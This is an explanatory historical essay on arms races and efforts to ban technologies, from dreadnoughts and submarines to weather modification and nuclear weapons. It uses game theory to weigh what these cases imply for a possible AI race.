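# Races to adopt technologies and efforts to prohibit them: what the historical cases show

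## What it means to race for a technology and what it means to prohibit one

Some technologies have spread because rivals raced to get them first. Governments have tried to ban other technologies entirely, or to limit them to those who already had them. Battleships before the First World War are a standard example of a race, and nuclear weapons are the best-known example of an effort to restrict a technology. People now cite both in arguments over artificial intelligence.

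In 1903 the Italian naval engineer Vittorio Cuniberti publicized the idea of a battleship whose main guns were all of the heaviest kind. The American, Italian and Japanese navies had plans for such ships, and Britain's admirals, led by Sir John Fisher, decided to "steal the lead" (Abbatiello 2016, *Dreadnought, HMS*). The Royal Navy had HMS Dreadnought in commission by December 1906, about a year after work on the hull began. The ship could fire eight 12-inch guns to one side, while its contemporaries could fire four, and its turbines could sustain almost 21 knots. The United States did not finish its first two ships of the type until early 1910. By 1914 every major navy measured its strength in dreadnoughts.

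States can also keep weapons for decades without using them in war. Nine states held about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on ballistic missiles at high alert, and all nine states were modernizing their arsenals. Yet no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

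States have both raced for the nuclear bomb and partly prohibited it. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build up their stockpiles, and the rules against the bomb cover some acts and some states but not others. Classifying the battleship as a case of racing and the bomb as a case of prohibition would therefore describe the bomb poorly.

### What counts as a race

A race to adopt is a contest in which each side hurries to put a technology to use because it expects to lose if a rival does so first. People also often use the word "race" for a contest to invent. The American atomic bomb project of the Second World War began as a contest to invent, because scientists feared that Germany would get there first and nobody yet knew whether a bomb would work. The dreadnought race was a race to adopt. Nobody in 1905 doubted that a ship could carry ten big guns. Cuniberti had already published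 the idea, and Fisher's builders used guns and turrets already finished for other ships so that Britain would have its ship sooner. Brazil, the third country to start building a dreadnought, invented nothing and ordered its ships from British yards. Argentina and Chile then placed orders abroad too.

A race to invent a technology tends to end when someone succeeds, but a race to adopt one can continue for as long as the competitors can fund it. Newer battleships had outclassed Dreadnought within five years, and the navies that had just bought one kind of ship had to consider buying another.

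Ordinary commercial competition differs from a race between states, although firms also adopt technologies partly because their rivals have them. A mill owner's better loom usually pays for itself whether or not the neighbouring mill buys one, a latecomer can order the same model next year, and both mills are subject to a government. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives the example of financial markets, where high-speed automated trading contributed to sudden "flash crashes" and regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. No regulator can do that to rival states, so any agreement to slow down has to come from the states themselves.

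A side is racing to adopt a technology if it would have moved more slowly had its rival stood still, though historians cannot always tell whether it would have. By this test, a firm that expects to fail if it comes second is racing and a navy that replaces worn-out ships on schedule is not, so the distinction does not fall neatly between firms and governments.

Neither side in a race needs to want a fight. In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis defined the "security dilemma" as a situation in which many of a state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe. Scharre gives poison gas as an example. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Both sides suffered more as a result, and neither gained a significant military advantage.

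An arms race is a race to adopt in which the technology is a weapon and each side builds up in response to the other. Some scholars set a stricter test. Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which Scharre uses, requires abnormal growth in military spending on both sides, above 10 per cent a year and sometimes as much as 20 to 25, compared with a historical norm of 4 or 5. Scharre concluded that military AI did not qualify, since it took up roughly $5 billion of an American defence budget of more than $700 billion in fiscal year 2020. That figure is too old to settle whether military AI qualifies now, but it is still useful to distinguish an arms race from a race to adopt, which can happen without one. Scharre allowed in the same article that nations "may very well be in a technology race to adopt AI" across their industries.

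### What a prohibition can forbid

A prohibition is a rule that forbids developing, possessing, spreading or using a technology. Some treaties specifically forbid testing, a stage of development that outsiders have some chance of detecting. A government can accept one of these rules and refuse the rest. For example, many states that signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925 promised not to use poison gas first but kept making and storing it.

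| What the rule forbids | A treaty with such a rule | Where nuclear weapons stand |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Most states have promised not to build them; the nine that have them are modernizing theirs |
| Testing | Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), on nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water | The 1963 treaty leaves underground tests alone; a 1996 treaty against all tests has never come into force |
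| Possession | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | No treaty in force sets any of the nine a date for giving them up |
| Spread | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nearly every state accepts the rule; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced that it was leaving |
| Use in war | Geneva Protocol (1925), on chemical and bacteriological weapons | No general ban on use binds a state that has them |

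The claim that nuclear weapons were prohibited is close to true of their spread, half true of testing, and false of possession by the states that already had them.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017 and in force since 2021, forbids nearly all activity involving these weapons, including developing, testing, producing, acquiring, possessing, stockpiling, using and threatening to use them. It has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, together a majority of the world's countries, according to the UN News report in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). But it binds only the states that join it, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

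The parties to the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. In their closing declaration they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", the Japanese news agency Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but not on how to fund it in the long run, according to the headline and opening of Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The conference's president came from South Africa, which, unlike most of the other parties, once had a nuclear weapons programme and dismantled it.

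### Holding back without a ban

Non-use means that somebody holds a technology but nobody uses it. It describes conduct, whereas a prohibition is a rule, and either can exist without the other. The nuclear-armed states have not used their weapons in war for eight decades, although no general ban stops them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but used chemical weapons on several occasions from 2014 onwards, as international inspectors later established, according to the yearbook summary by SIPRI (2026). "Use" here excludes threats, although a government that threatens a neighbour with a missile gains something from the missile even if it never launches it.

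Restraint means holding back from a technology that one could pursue, with or without a treaty. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas defines it more narrowly as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. One of his cases is "death dust", radioactive material for use as a weapon, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. The condition that one could pursue the technology makes some cases hard to classify. If a government dropped a project because its engineers thought it would never work, it is doubtful that this was restraint, and Maas acknowledges that the reasons are often hard to untangle.

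Arms control means agreed limits on weapons between states that remain rivals. These limits include bans and ceilings on numbers. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set ceilings on battleships. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but only for two countries. Signing such an agreement does not prove that rivals have become friendlier. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims that negotiators have: to reduce armaments as such, to get rid of the weapons that most tempt a state to strike first, and to keep an advantage over the other side. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s also served the last aim, since Britain and the United States held Japan to six tons of warship for every ten of their own.

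Non-proliferation means keeping a weapon from spreading to more states, and by itself it places no obligations on states that already have the weapon. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore rests on what SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, calls a "grand bargain", in which other states forgo nuclear weapons if the nuclear powers move towards disarmament.

### One technology, two uses

A dual-use technology, such as uranium enrichment, has both civil and military applications. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent of the isotope that splits readily. Most power stations need fuel with about 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb-maker wants around 90 per cent. To reach that level, the operator can use the same kind of centrifuge and run the material through many more times. SIPRI concludes that every state with a civil nuclear industry is capable of producing fissile material, the explosive ingredient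 of a nuclear weapon.

Dreadnoughts had no peaceful use, but nuclear technology can produce electricity as well as bombs. To keep bombs from spreading, governments must either give up nuclear power stations too or monitor them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on monitoring by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Monitoring can fail for reasons that have little to do with the technology. In Iran, continuous monitoring of nuclear facilities ended after Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. AI is an even harder case if Scharre is right that it resembles electricity or the internal combustion engine more than a missile.

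### Racing and restricting at the same time

Governments can race for a technology and restrict it at the same time, as they have with nuclear weapons for most of the time they have existed. The United States and the Soviet Union were building more warheads when they agreed in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty that other states should have none. The treaty is still in force today, while China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, to about 620 warheads.

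A technology's status also changes with time. States raced to build battleships before 1914 and agreed to limit them in 1922, but the limits lapsed after Japan left the treaty system in the 1930s. Nuclear arms may be going the same way. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving them without a binding limit for the first time since 1972. The world total of warheads is still falling, but only because the two countries are dismantling old ones, and SIPRI expects new deployments to outpace dismantling soon. A description of a technology as "prohibited" or "raced for" therefore needs to specify the date, the states concerned and the act in question.

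### Four views and three questions

Four explanations compete for why some technologies ended in a rush and others under limits.

- Competition decides: rivals will adopt any technology that promises a real advantage, because none of them can afford to be the one without it.
- Restraint is common: governments and firms have given up promising technologies far more often than people remember, since a machine that nobody built leaves little trace.
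- The technology's features decide: a limit can hold if outsiders can tell the military use from the civil one and can check without seeing too much else.
- The contest is over good adoption: getting a technology first matters less than having the institutions to use it well.

One person can hold more than one of these views. Maas argues that restraint is common, but also that AI lacks many of the features that made past weapons bans possible. Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition". This is close to the last view, but his account of the security dilemma fits a belief in competition equally well.

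The views differ on three questions that the historical record can help answer. One is whether the rivals were racing at all. Even the Anglo-German naval race is in dispute. Dirk Bönker, in 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), reports that many historians of the Royal Navy now play down how much Germany mattered to British policy. If they are right, the standard example of competition forcing adoption is weaker than it looks.

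Another open question is why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation would fit the view that competition determines what states do with a technology, because each side would be holding back for its own advantage. A moral norm against use would be evidence that restraint can work, and luck would support neither view.

The remaining question is whether bans survive when governments want the banned weapon. Armies can easily keep a ban on a weapon they have already lost interest in, so their compliance is weak evidence that bans work. Stronger evidence comes from wars in which a government had the means to use a banned weapon and believed it would help.

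## The view that competition makes adoption unavoidable

The argument that competition makes adoption unavoidable depends on two conditions. The technology must give a real advantage to whoever has it, and rivals must be unable to trust each other not to adopt it. Where both hold, each rival will adopt the technology, even if all of them would have been better off without it. This can happen even if nobody is greedy or foolish, and foreseeing it does little to prevent it.

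Machine guns are a small example. Russia and Britain had them in their divisions by 1904, but the German army resisted. Erich Ludendorff, a leading member of its General Staff, prided himself on telling useful weapons from "humbug". Brose (2014), in *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, writes that the Germans soon bought machine guns anyway to avoid being outgunned. Brose thinks this was the general pattern in Europe, where powers found it hard to reject a new device once one or two others had adopted it.

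### Why both sides adopt

Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to adopt a new weapon, and neither can see the other's decision in time to react. The table gives both states' scores for each outcome, with A's first, and higher scores are better.

| | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 3 by refraining and 4 by adopting. If B adopts, A gets 1 by refraining and 2 by adopting. A's planners should therefore adopt whatever they expect B to do. B's planners reason the same way, so both states adopt and get 2, when they could have had 3 if both had refrained.

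Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to refrain don't solve it, because a state that believes its rival's promise can still raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by adopting.

Real planners have reasoned in roughly this way. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain and Russia both built railways, Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, but if only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that it leaves out the possibility that neither side would build, which is the 3, 3 box. A planner who overlooks that outcome has no reason to look for an agreement.

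### When restraint pays more than a lead

The result depends on the payoffs. Suppose the weapon is so expensive or dangerous that each state would rather neither had it than be the only one to have it. Mutual restraint is now worth 5 to each state, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| | B refrains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A now does better by refraining too, because it gets 5 instead of 4. If B adopts, A should still adopt, because it gets 2 instead of 1. It is therefore stable for both states to refrain, and also for both to adopt. This is an assurance problem, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Neither state wants to cheat, but each may adopt out of fear that the other will.

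The table also shows how much A needs to trust B. If B refrains with probability *p*, A can expect 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, from refraining, and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, from adopting. Refraining is better when *p* is above one half. The two sides need less trust when they have more to lose from a race. If mutual restraint were worth 10 instead of 5, for example, the threshold would fall to one in seven.

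*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this reasoning to a race for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In its example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice for a side that puts the chance of its rival doing the same above one in nine, so the article concludes that even very imperfect inspections could be good enough. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on governments accepting these payoffs. A government that valued a lone lead at 12 would be back in a prisoner's dilemma and would want to race however much it trusted its rival.

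Both tables also assume that the two states are equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption in a model of a possible halt to superintelligence development. The temptation to race in this model is strongest when the two states are neck and neck. Over a range of values, the leader prefers to pause, but the state behind keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake.

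Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two states can both have reason to refrain if they face the same choice every year. If each refrains for as long as the other does, then with the original numbers, a state that cheats gets 4 points instead of 3 in the first year, but 2 instead of 3 in every later year, once the other side responds. Cheating then makes sense only for a state that cares little about the future, can hide the cheating for a long time, or expects a lead decisive enough to end the contest.

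Jervis puts most weight on how badly a state suffers if it holds back alone. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. During the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters expected catastrophe. They disagreed about how bad it would be to hold back alone, the outcome scored 1 in the table.

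So "unavoidable" is too strong as a general claim, though it may be right where leading alone is worth more than mutual restraint and coming second is ruinous. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* goes further and argues that both games are usually inadequate models of the problem. Governments choose how many weapons to build as well as whether to build them, and they usually have more than one rival.

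### Battleships, 1906–1914

The Anglo-German naval race looks at first like a prisoner's dilemma. Germany had been building up its fleet since the Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900, and was aiming for two capital ships (the largest warships) to every three British ones. HMS Dreadnought then made every older battleship less valuable, which eroded Britain's lead. In 1904 the Royal Navy had 39 battleships built or under way, against Germany's 24. Germany moved to three of the new large ships a year under its Navy Bill of 1906, and to four a year under the bill of 1908, according to Dirk Bönker in 1914-1918-Online.

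Britain's Liberal government tried to hold back by including only two large ships in its 1908 programme. On 16 March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told the House of Commons that this attempt to slow the pace by example had failed (Hansard 1909). He stated the competitive view clearly, saying that the limits of the British navy "must be fixed by the progress of foreign Powers". He compared an old battleship to ageing machinery that a manufacturer has to replace once competitors install something better.

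A year earlier the Admiralty had expected Germany to have nine dreadnought-type ships by early 1911. McKenna now expected 13 during 1911, and possibly 17 by April 1912. In two years Germany had gone from almost no slipways large enough to build such ships to 14, with three more under construction. McKenna asked for £35.1 million, an increase of £2.8 million, to start four large ships. He also wanted authority to order four more if Germany sped up, which would bring Britain's total to 20 by March 1912.

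The opposition's slogan was "We want eight and we won't wait". The government eventually ordered all eight, although its fears of German acceleration were exaggerated. The next year's naval estimates were £40.6 million (Hansard 1910).

Germany could not keep up with Britain in the naval race, which Bönker thinks was decided almost as soon as it started. In 1913 Britain spent £48.8 million on its navy and Germany £23.8 million, by Brose's figures. Germany also had to pay for an army that cost £78.3 million, nearly three times as much as Britain's, because it had France on one side and Russia on the other. Britain could tax incomes and wealth nationally, while the German government was limited to taxes on consumption until 1913 and borrowed the money for half of its new dreadnoughts. After 1911 Germany's shipbuilding budgets fell by 15 per cent as army spending rose. Britain entered the war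 with 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers (faster ships with thinner armour) in service or under construction, and Germany with 26.

No treaty brought this about. In 1909 Germany offered to slow its shipbuilding if Britain first promised to stay neutral in a continental war. Britain wanted the slowdown first and refused to promise neutrality at all. Winston Churchill, who took over the navy in 1911, then proposed a "naval holiday". As the historian John H. Maurer (2014) recounts, Churchill told Parliament in March 1912 that if Germany dropped the three large ships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop five. The Kaiser replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. In October 1913 Churchill offered to cancel four ships if Germany cancelled two, which would have saved Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German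 programme, said in February 1914 that Germany would reject even a formal proposal. Many in London also disliked the idea, including the Conservatives and senior Foreign Office officials.

The offers of mutual restraint would have limited shipbuilding and saved both sides money, but Britain would have kept its naval lead. Tirpitz had built his fleet to challenge that lead, so he had little to gain from accepting.

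Britain and Germany also had different stakes. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, said that if Germany won control of the sea, its army could conquer Britain, whereas "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis thinks Grey was only half right, because the British navy could still take German colonies and trade hostage. Even so, coming second at sea would have been far worse for Britain than for Germany, and a payoff table with the same numbers for both sides doesn't show that difference.

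Competition explains why Germany built dreadnoughts. Once Britain had one, a navy without them could hardly expect to fight the Royal Navy. Competition also explains why Britain responded in 1909. It explains much less well why the race slackened. Germany fell behind and spent more on soldiers, without a treaty and before any war, because it could no longer afford both the naval race and a larger army. If rivals had no choice but to match each other, Germany would have kept matching Britain until it ran out of money or went to war over the fleet.

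A defender of the competitive view can reasonably answer that Germany cut back at sea because it was in another race on land. But that is a large concession, because it means that a government can decide which rivals matter most and stop trying to match the others.

Although the naval race slackened, Britain and Germany both went on building warships until war broke out in 1914, as the Churchill Archives Centre notes, and Germany kept the dreadnoughts it had. Historians disagree about how much the race contributed to the war. Brose argues that it helped draw Britain in, while Bönker thinks it did not cause the decision to go to war but left much hostility and distrust.

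### Bombing from the air, 1899–1945

The first ban on air bombardment came before the aeroplane. Russia put the subject on the agenda of the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*. The delegates agreed to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The declaration, which the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes as *Declaration (IV,1)*, applied only in wars between states that had accepted it. The ban took effect on 4 September 1900 and ended on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank.

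The five-year limit was an American idea. William Crozier, an army captain in the American delegation, argued that the balloons of the day were too inaccurate to be much use, but that a better aircraft might one day settle a battle quickly and save lives. The delegates therefore gave up a weapon that barely worked without permanently giving up better aircraft.

In 1907 a second conference renewed the ban until "the close of the Third Peace Conference", in the words of the *Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1915). War broke out before a third conference could meet, so the ban has technically never expired, and lagen.nu still lists it as in force. The ban's survival has made no practical difference. Britain and the United States accepted the renewal, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign it.

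By then aircraft were becoming useful. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions in Libya. German airships bombed Liège in August 1914 and London from May 1915. Air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War.

Lawyers from six countries met at The Hague in the winter of 1922–23 and drafted rules that would have outlawed bombing meant to terrorize civilians and limited attacks to military objectives. Bombers would have had to spare any objective they could not hit without bombing civilians indiscriminately. No government ratified the rules. At the disarmament conference in Geneva ten years later, Britain proposed to abolish bombing from the air except for "police purposes" in remote regions, but that proposal also failed.

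On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the governments at war not to bomb civilians in undefended cities. Britain, France and Germany all agreed. German aircraft bombed Warsaw heavily that month, but Britain and Germany mostly avoided bombing each other's cities for eight months. German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, and the British cabinet approved raids on the industrial Ruhr the next day. On the night of 24 August, German crews bombed London, apparently by mistake, and British aircraft attacked Berlin the following night. In September Germany began the Blitz, which killed more than 40,000 civilians, and five years later a single American raid on Tokyo killed perhaps twice as many.

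This record fits the competitive view well up to 1918, because support for a ban faded as the weapon improved. The months before May 1940 look more like an assurance problem. Each side feared the other's bombers, and both seem to have preferred mutual restraint to all-out bombing of cities. A series of attacks and reprisals ended that restraint, and at least one of them probably resulted from a navigation error.

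Competition explains less about why bombers came to target whole cities. In August 1941 a British study of aerial photographs found that only about one in three crews thought to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Crews could find a city at night, and in February 1942 Bomber Command received orders to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Germany had bombed British cities first, and many people in Britain wanted to hit back, but inaccuracy influenced the choice of target as much as rivalry did.

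The condition that the technology must give a *real* advantage is also a problem. Between the wars, many air strategists expected bombing to break a country's morale within weeks, but it did not do so in Britain or Germany. Governments built bomber fleets because they expected an advantage. That expectation is enough to start a race, but it may not show that they had no choice.

### Submarines and merchant ships, 1930–1946

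Under the old law of naval war, a warship that met an enemy merchant ship had to stop and search it, and normally could not sink it until the people on board were safe. A cruiser could do this, but a submarine had no room for passengers and had to surface to carry out the search. Surfacing gave up its main advantage, concealment, and left it where a single shell might sink it.

In the First World War, Germany began sinking ships without warning in 1915, held back for a time under American pressure, and started again in February 1917. Breaking the rule against such attacks gave Germany an advantage, but it also brought the United States into the war in April 1917.

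After the First World War, Britain wanted to abolish submarines, but France would not agree, so governments settled for limiting how navies could use them. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 put submarines under the same rules as surface ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if land or another vessel was near enough to make them safe in the prevailing weather. Most of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no end date, and a protocol signed that November repeated its rules word for word. Germany accepted the protocol within weeks, and more than forty states had accepted the rules by the time war broke out in 1939.

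The rules began to fail in the Atlantic on 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, when a German submarine sank the British liner Athenia without warning and killed more than a hundred people. Hitler had ordered submarine commanders to follow the rules, and Germany denied responsibility. Britain then armed its merchant ships, told their crews to report submarines by radio, and announced on 1 October that it had ordered them to ram submarines if they could. A German commander who surfaced to give a warning now risked his boat. Germany loosened its orders in stages, and in August 1940 it declared a zone around Britain in which its submarines would sink ships on sight.

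Hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan, without any intermediate stages. American submarines sank more than 1,100 Japanese merchant ships, totaling about 4.8 million tons, and severely damaged an economy that depended on imports.

After the war the Allies tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy, before the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg. In its judgment of 1 October 1946, the tribunal declined to hold him guilty over attacks on armed British merchant ships, but found that sinking neutral ships without warning in the declared zones had violated the 1936 protocol. The judges also had evidence that Britain had ordered its forces in May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and a statement from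 Admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Because of this evidence, they did not base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the law of submarine warfare. He received ten years for other crimes.

Of the three cases, this one best supports the competitive view. Governments had accepted a clear rule in peacetime, the banned method had great military value, and navies on opposing sides dropped the rule once they were fighting for survival. The American order is especially strong evidence because the US Navy issued it without waiting to see how Japanese submarines would treat merchant ships, just as a planner in a prisoner's dilemma does not need to guess what the other side will do.

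Japan is harder to reconcile with this view, because competition gave it strong reason to copy the American submarine campaign and it largely failed to do so. It had good submarines and an enemy with very long supply lines, but its navy regarded warships as the proper target and never attacked merchant shipping on anything like the American scale.

Some limits on submarine warfare held. In March 1944 the crew of a German submarine fired on survivors of the Greek steamer Peleus. A British military court sentenced the commander, Heinz Eck, to death, and a firing squad shot him in November 1945. Other submariners, including some on the Allied side, also killed shipwrecked people, but no major navy in the Atlantic openly adopted this as policy. Sinking ships without warning could help win the war, while killing survivors usually gained very little.

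## The view that valuable technologies are often held back

Matthijs Maas thinks the spread of technology looks more inevitable than it is, because abandoned projects are harder to study than completed ones. Governments built thousands of battleships, bombers and submarines, but a project that a government considered and dropped leaves little behind except a file.

Maas's 2022 Verfassungsblog essay drew on a survey of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. In a forum comment about the project, he said the list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more analysis, so the figure is best read as a count of leads to investigate.

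### What goes missing from the record

Maas finds six causes of long delays. Sometimes nobody noticed an easy improvement. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a simple device for sending thread across a loom, appeared in 1733. Sometimes people misunderstood the law. In England, investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The remaining causes are local taste, government orders, feuds among officials, and earlier investments that drew money and talent elsewhere. Maas suggests that such investments may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, by decades, because early funding and hardware favoured programs built on symbols and rules.

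He also lists projects that governments dropped on purpose. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, a planned national computer network. States began or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most of these ended without a bomb.

Maas argues that any such list is probably too short. Some decisions left no public record, and others survive only as footnotes. Historians may also wrongly assume that a government dropped a risky project because it would never have worked. *Technologies in Decline*, a collection of studies of declining technologies, describes a similar "innovation bias", which it traces to modern societies' faith in technology as a means of progress.

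The argument is convincing about the direction of the error, but it can't be used to estimate how large the error is. Many bad ideas also disappear from the record. If every dropped project counts as restraint, restraint will look common whatever governments' reasons were. Maas himself found that real concern about risks, treaties or reputation explained the decision to drop a project in only "a few cases".

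Electric cars sold about as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s. Maas attributes their decline to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. But the batteries of the time were heavy and stored little energy, so buyers who wanted to tour had a good practical reason to choose petrol.

A case is strong evidence against the competitive view if the technology worked, or probably would have, and the government or firm that gave it up stood to gain from having it. Few of the military cases clearly meet both conditions.

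### Rain on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds with silver iodide or lead iodide over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos and Cambodia that supplied communist forces in South Vietnam. Silver iodide crystals resemble ice, so water droplets that are below freezing but still liquid freeze onto them and fall as rain. According to *The True History of Weaponized Weather and Operation Popeye in Southeast Asia* (Reade, 2024), the planners hoped to lengthen the monsoon by 30 to 45 days and turn the roads to mud.

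Geographical Imaginations' *Popeye the Weatherman* reports that the military had carried out 56 trial seedings starting in October 1966 and judged the method a "valuable tactical weapon". The State Department agreed to the operation only provisionally and wanted the flights to end if they became legally or politically controversial, according to The VVA Veteran, a magazine for Vietnam veterans.

Nobody could establish how well the seeding worked, because there was no way to know how much rain would have fallen without it. American intelligence estimated that seeding increased rainfall by up to 30 per cent in limited areas. The CIA's declassified paper *Weather Modification in Southeast Asia* claims "dramatic success" for one experiment in making mud, in which a road slid into a valley.

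The rainmaking flights became controversial after journalists exposed them, and they ended in July 1972, after five years. That same month the US government renounced climate modification as a weapon, even if it became feasible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Environmental Modification Convention*. But climate modification means changing an area's weather over the long term, which was still only theoretical. The government took no explicit stand against short-term rainmaking, as Carnegie Council pointed out.

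A treaty followed slowly. Senator Claiborne Pell received a secret briefing on the operation in March 1974 and published the transcript in May. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed that July to hold talks, and presented identical draft treaties in August 1975. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, according to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. The convention opened for signature in 1977 and now has 78 parties.

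The parties promise not to use environmental modification against one another in hostile ways that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. FAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* records that the negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. Any one of the three conditions is enough, so lengthening the monsoon over Laos would probably have qualified. The treaty does not restrict research or peaceful use. A party that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The parties held review conferences in 1984 and 1992, but fewer than ten wanted a third when the UN later asked.

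The rainmaking flights of the Vietnam era stopped almost five years before anyone signed the convention, so the dates don't support Maas's claim that treaties ended the era's weather programmes. Publicity and doubts about whether rainmaking was worth the trouble are a better explanation. By the mid-1970s, American officials said that such techniques had no major role in their military planning. The treaty may have discouraged later attempts, but it is weak evidence that governments will give up a weapon they value.

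### Radioactive dust and a nuclear-powered missile

Radiological weapons, the "death dust" on Maas's list, spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. In 1941, before anyone knew whether an atomic bomb would work, a committee advising the US government suggested that aircraft could scatter such material over enemy territory. Two years later the physicists Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi discussed using it to poison German food, though Oppenheimer thought they should not try unless they could kill half a million people.

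The US Army tested radiological munitions in Utah from 1949 to 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own in the 1950s. Material that is radioactive enough to harm people quickly also tends to decay quickly. Tantalum-182, which the Army used, loses half its radioactivity in about four months, so the Army would have had to keep replacing its stockpile, using reactors that could have been making plutonium for bombs. Hydrogen bombs could contaminate large areas too, and they could also destroy cities. Both countries lost interest in radiological weapons during the 1950s.

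The United States and the Soviet Union did not propose a treaty against radiological weapons until 1979, and the disarmament conference in Geneva never agreed on one. The two superpowers held back without a ban, but they gave up very little by doing so. Iraq also dropped its project, after testing a radiological bomb in 1987 with disappointing results.

The American plan for a nuclear-powered cruise missile is a better example for Maas because the engine worked. The project, called Pluto, began in 1957. The missile would have drawn in air, heated it in an unshielded reactor and pushed it out behind. It could have flown close to the ground at about three times the speed of sound for as long as the reactor lasted, and would have dropped several hydrogen bombs on the way. In May 1964 engineers in Nevada ran a full-scale engine at full power for about five minutes. The government cancelled the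 project that July, after spending about $260 million.

Officials had several reasons for cancelling the missile. It would have spread radiation over any country it crossed, including allies, and nobody had a safe way to test it in flight. It also looked provocative. Above all, the United States now had ballistic missiles, which were cheaper, reached Soviet targets in half an hour and could not be shot down by the defences of the day. Fear of the weapon made it easier to cancel, but the government seems very unlikely to have cancelled it if it had not had ballistic missiles.

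Russia later took up the same idea. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, and presented it as an answer to American missile defences. In October 2025 the head of Russia's general staff said that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. The United States has kept to its 1964 decision for more than sixty years, but that decision did not bind other countries, and Russia saw more value in the idea because it wanted to get past missile defences.

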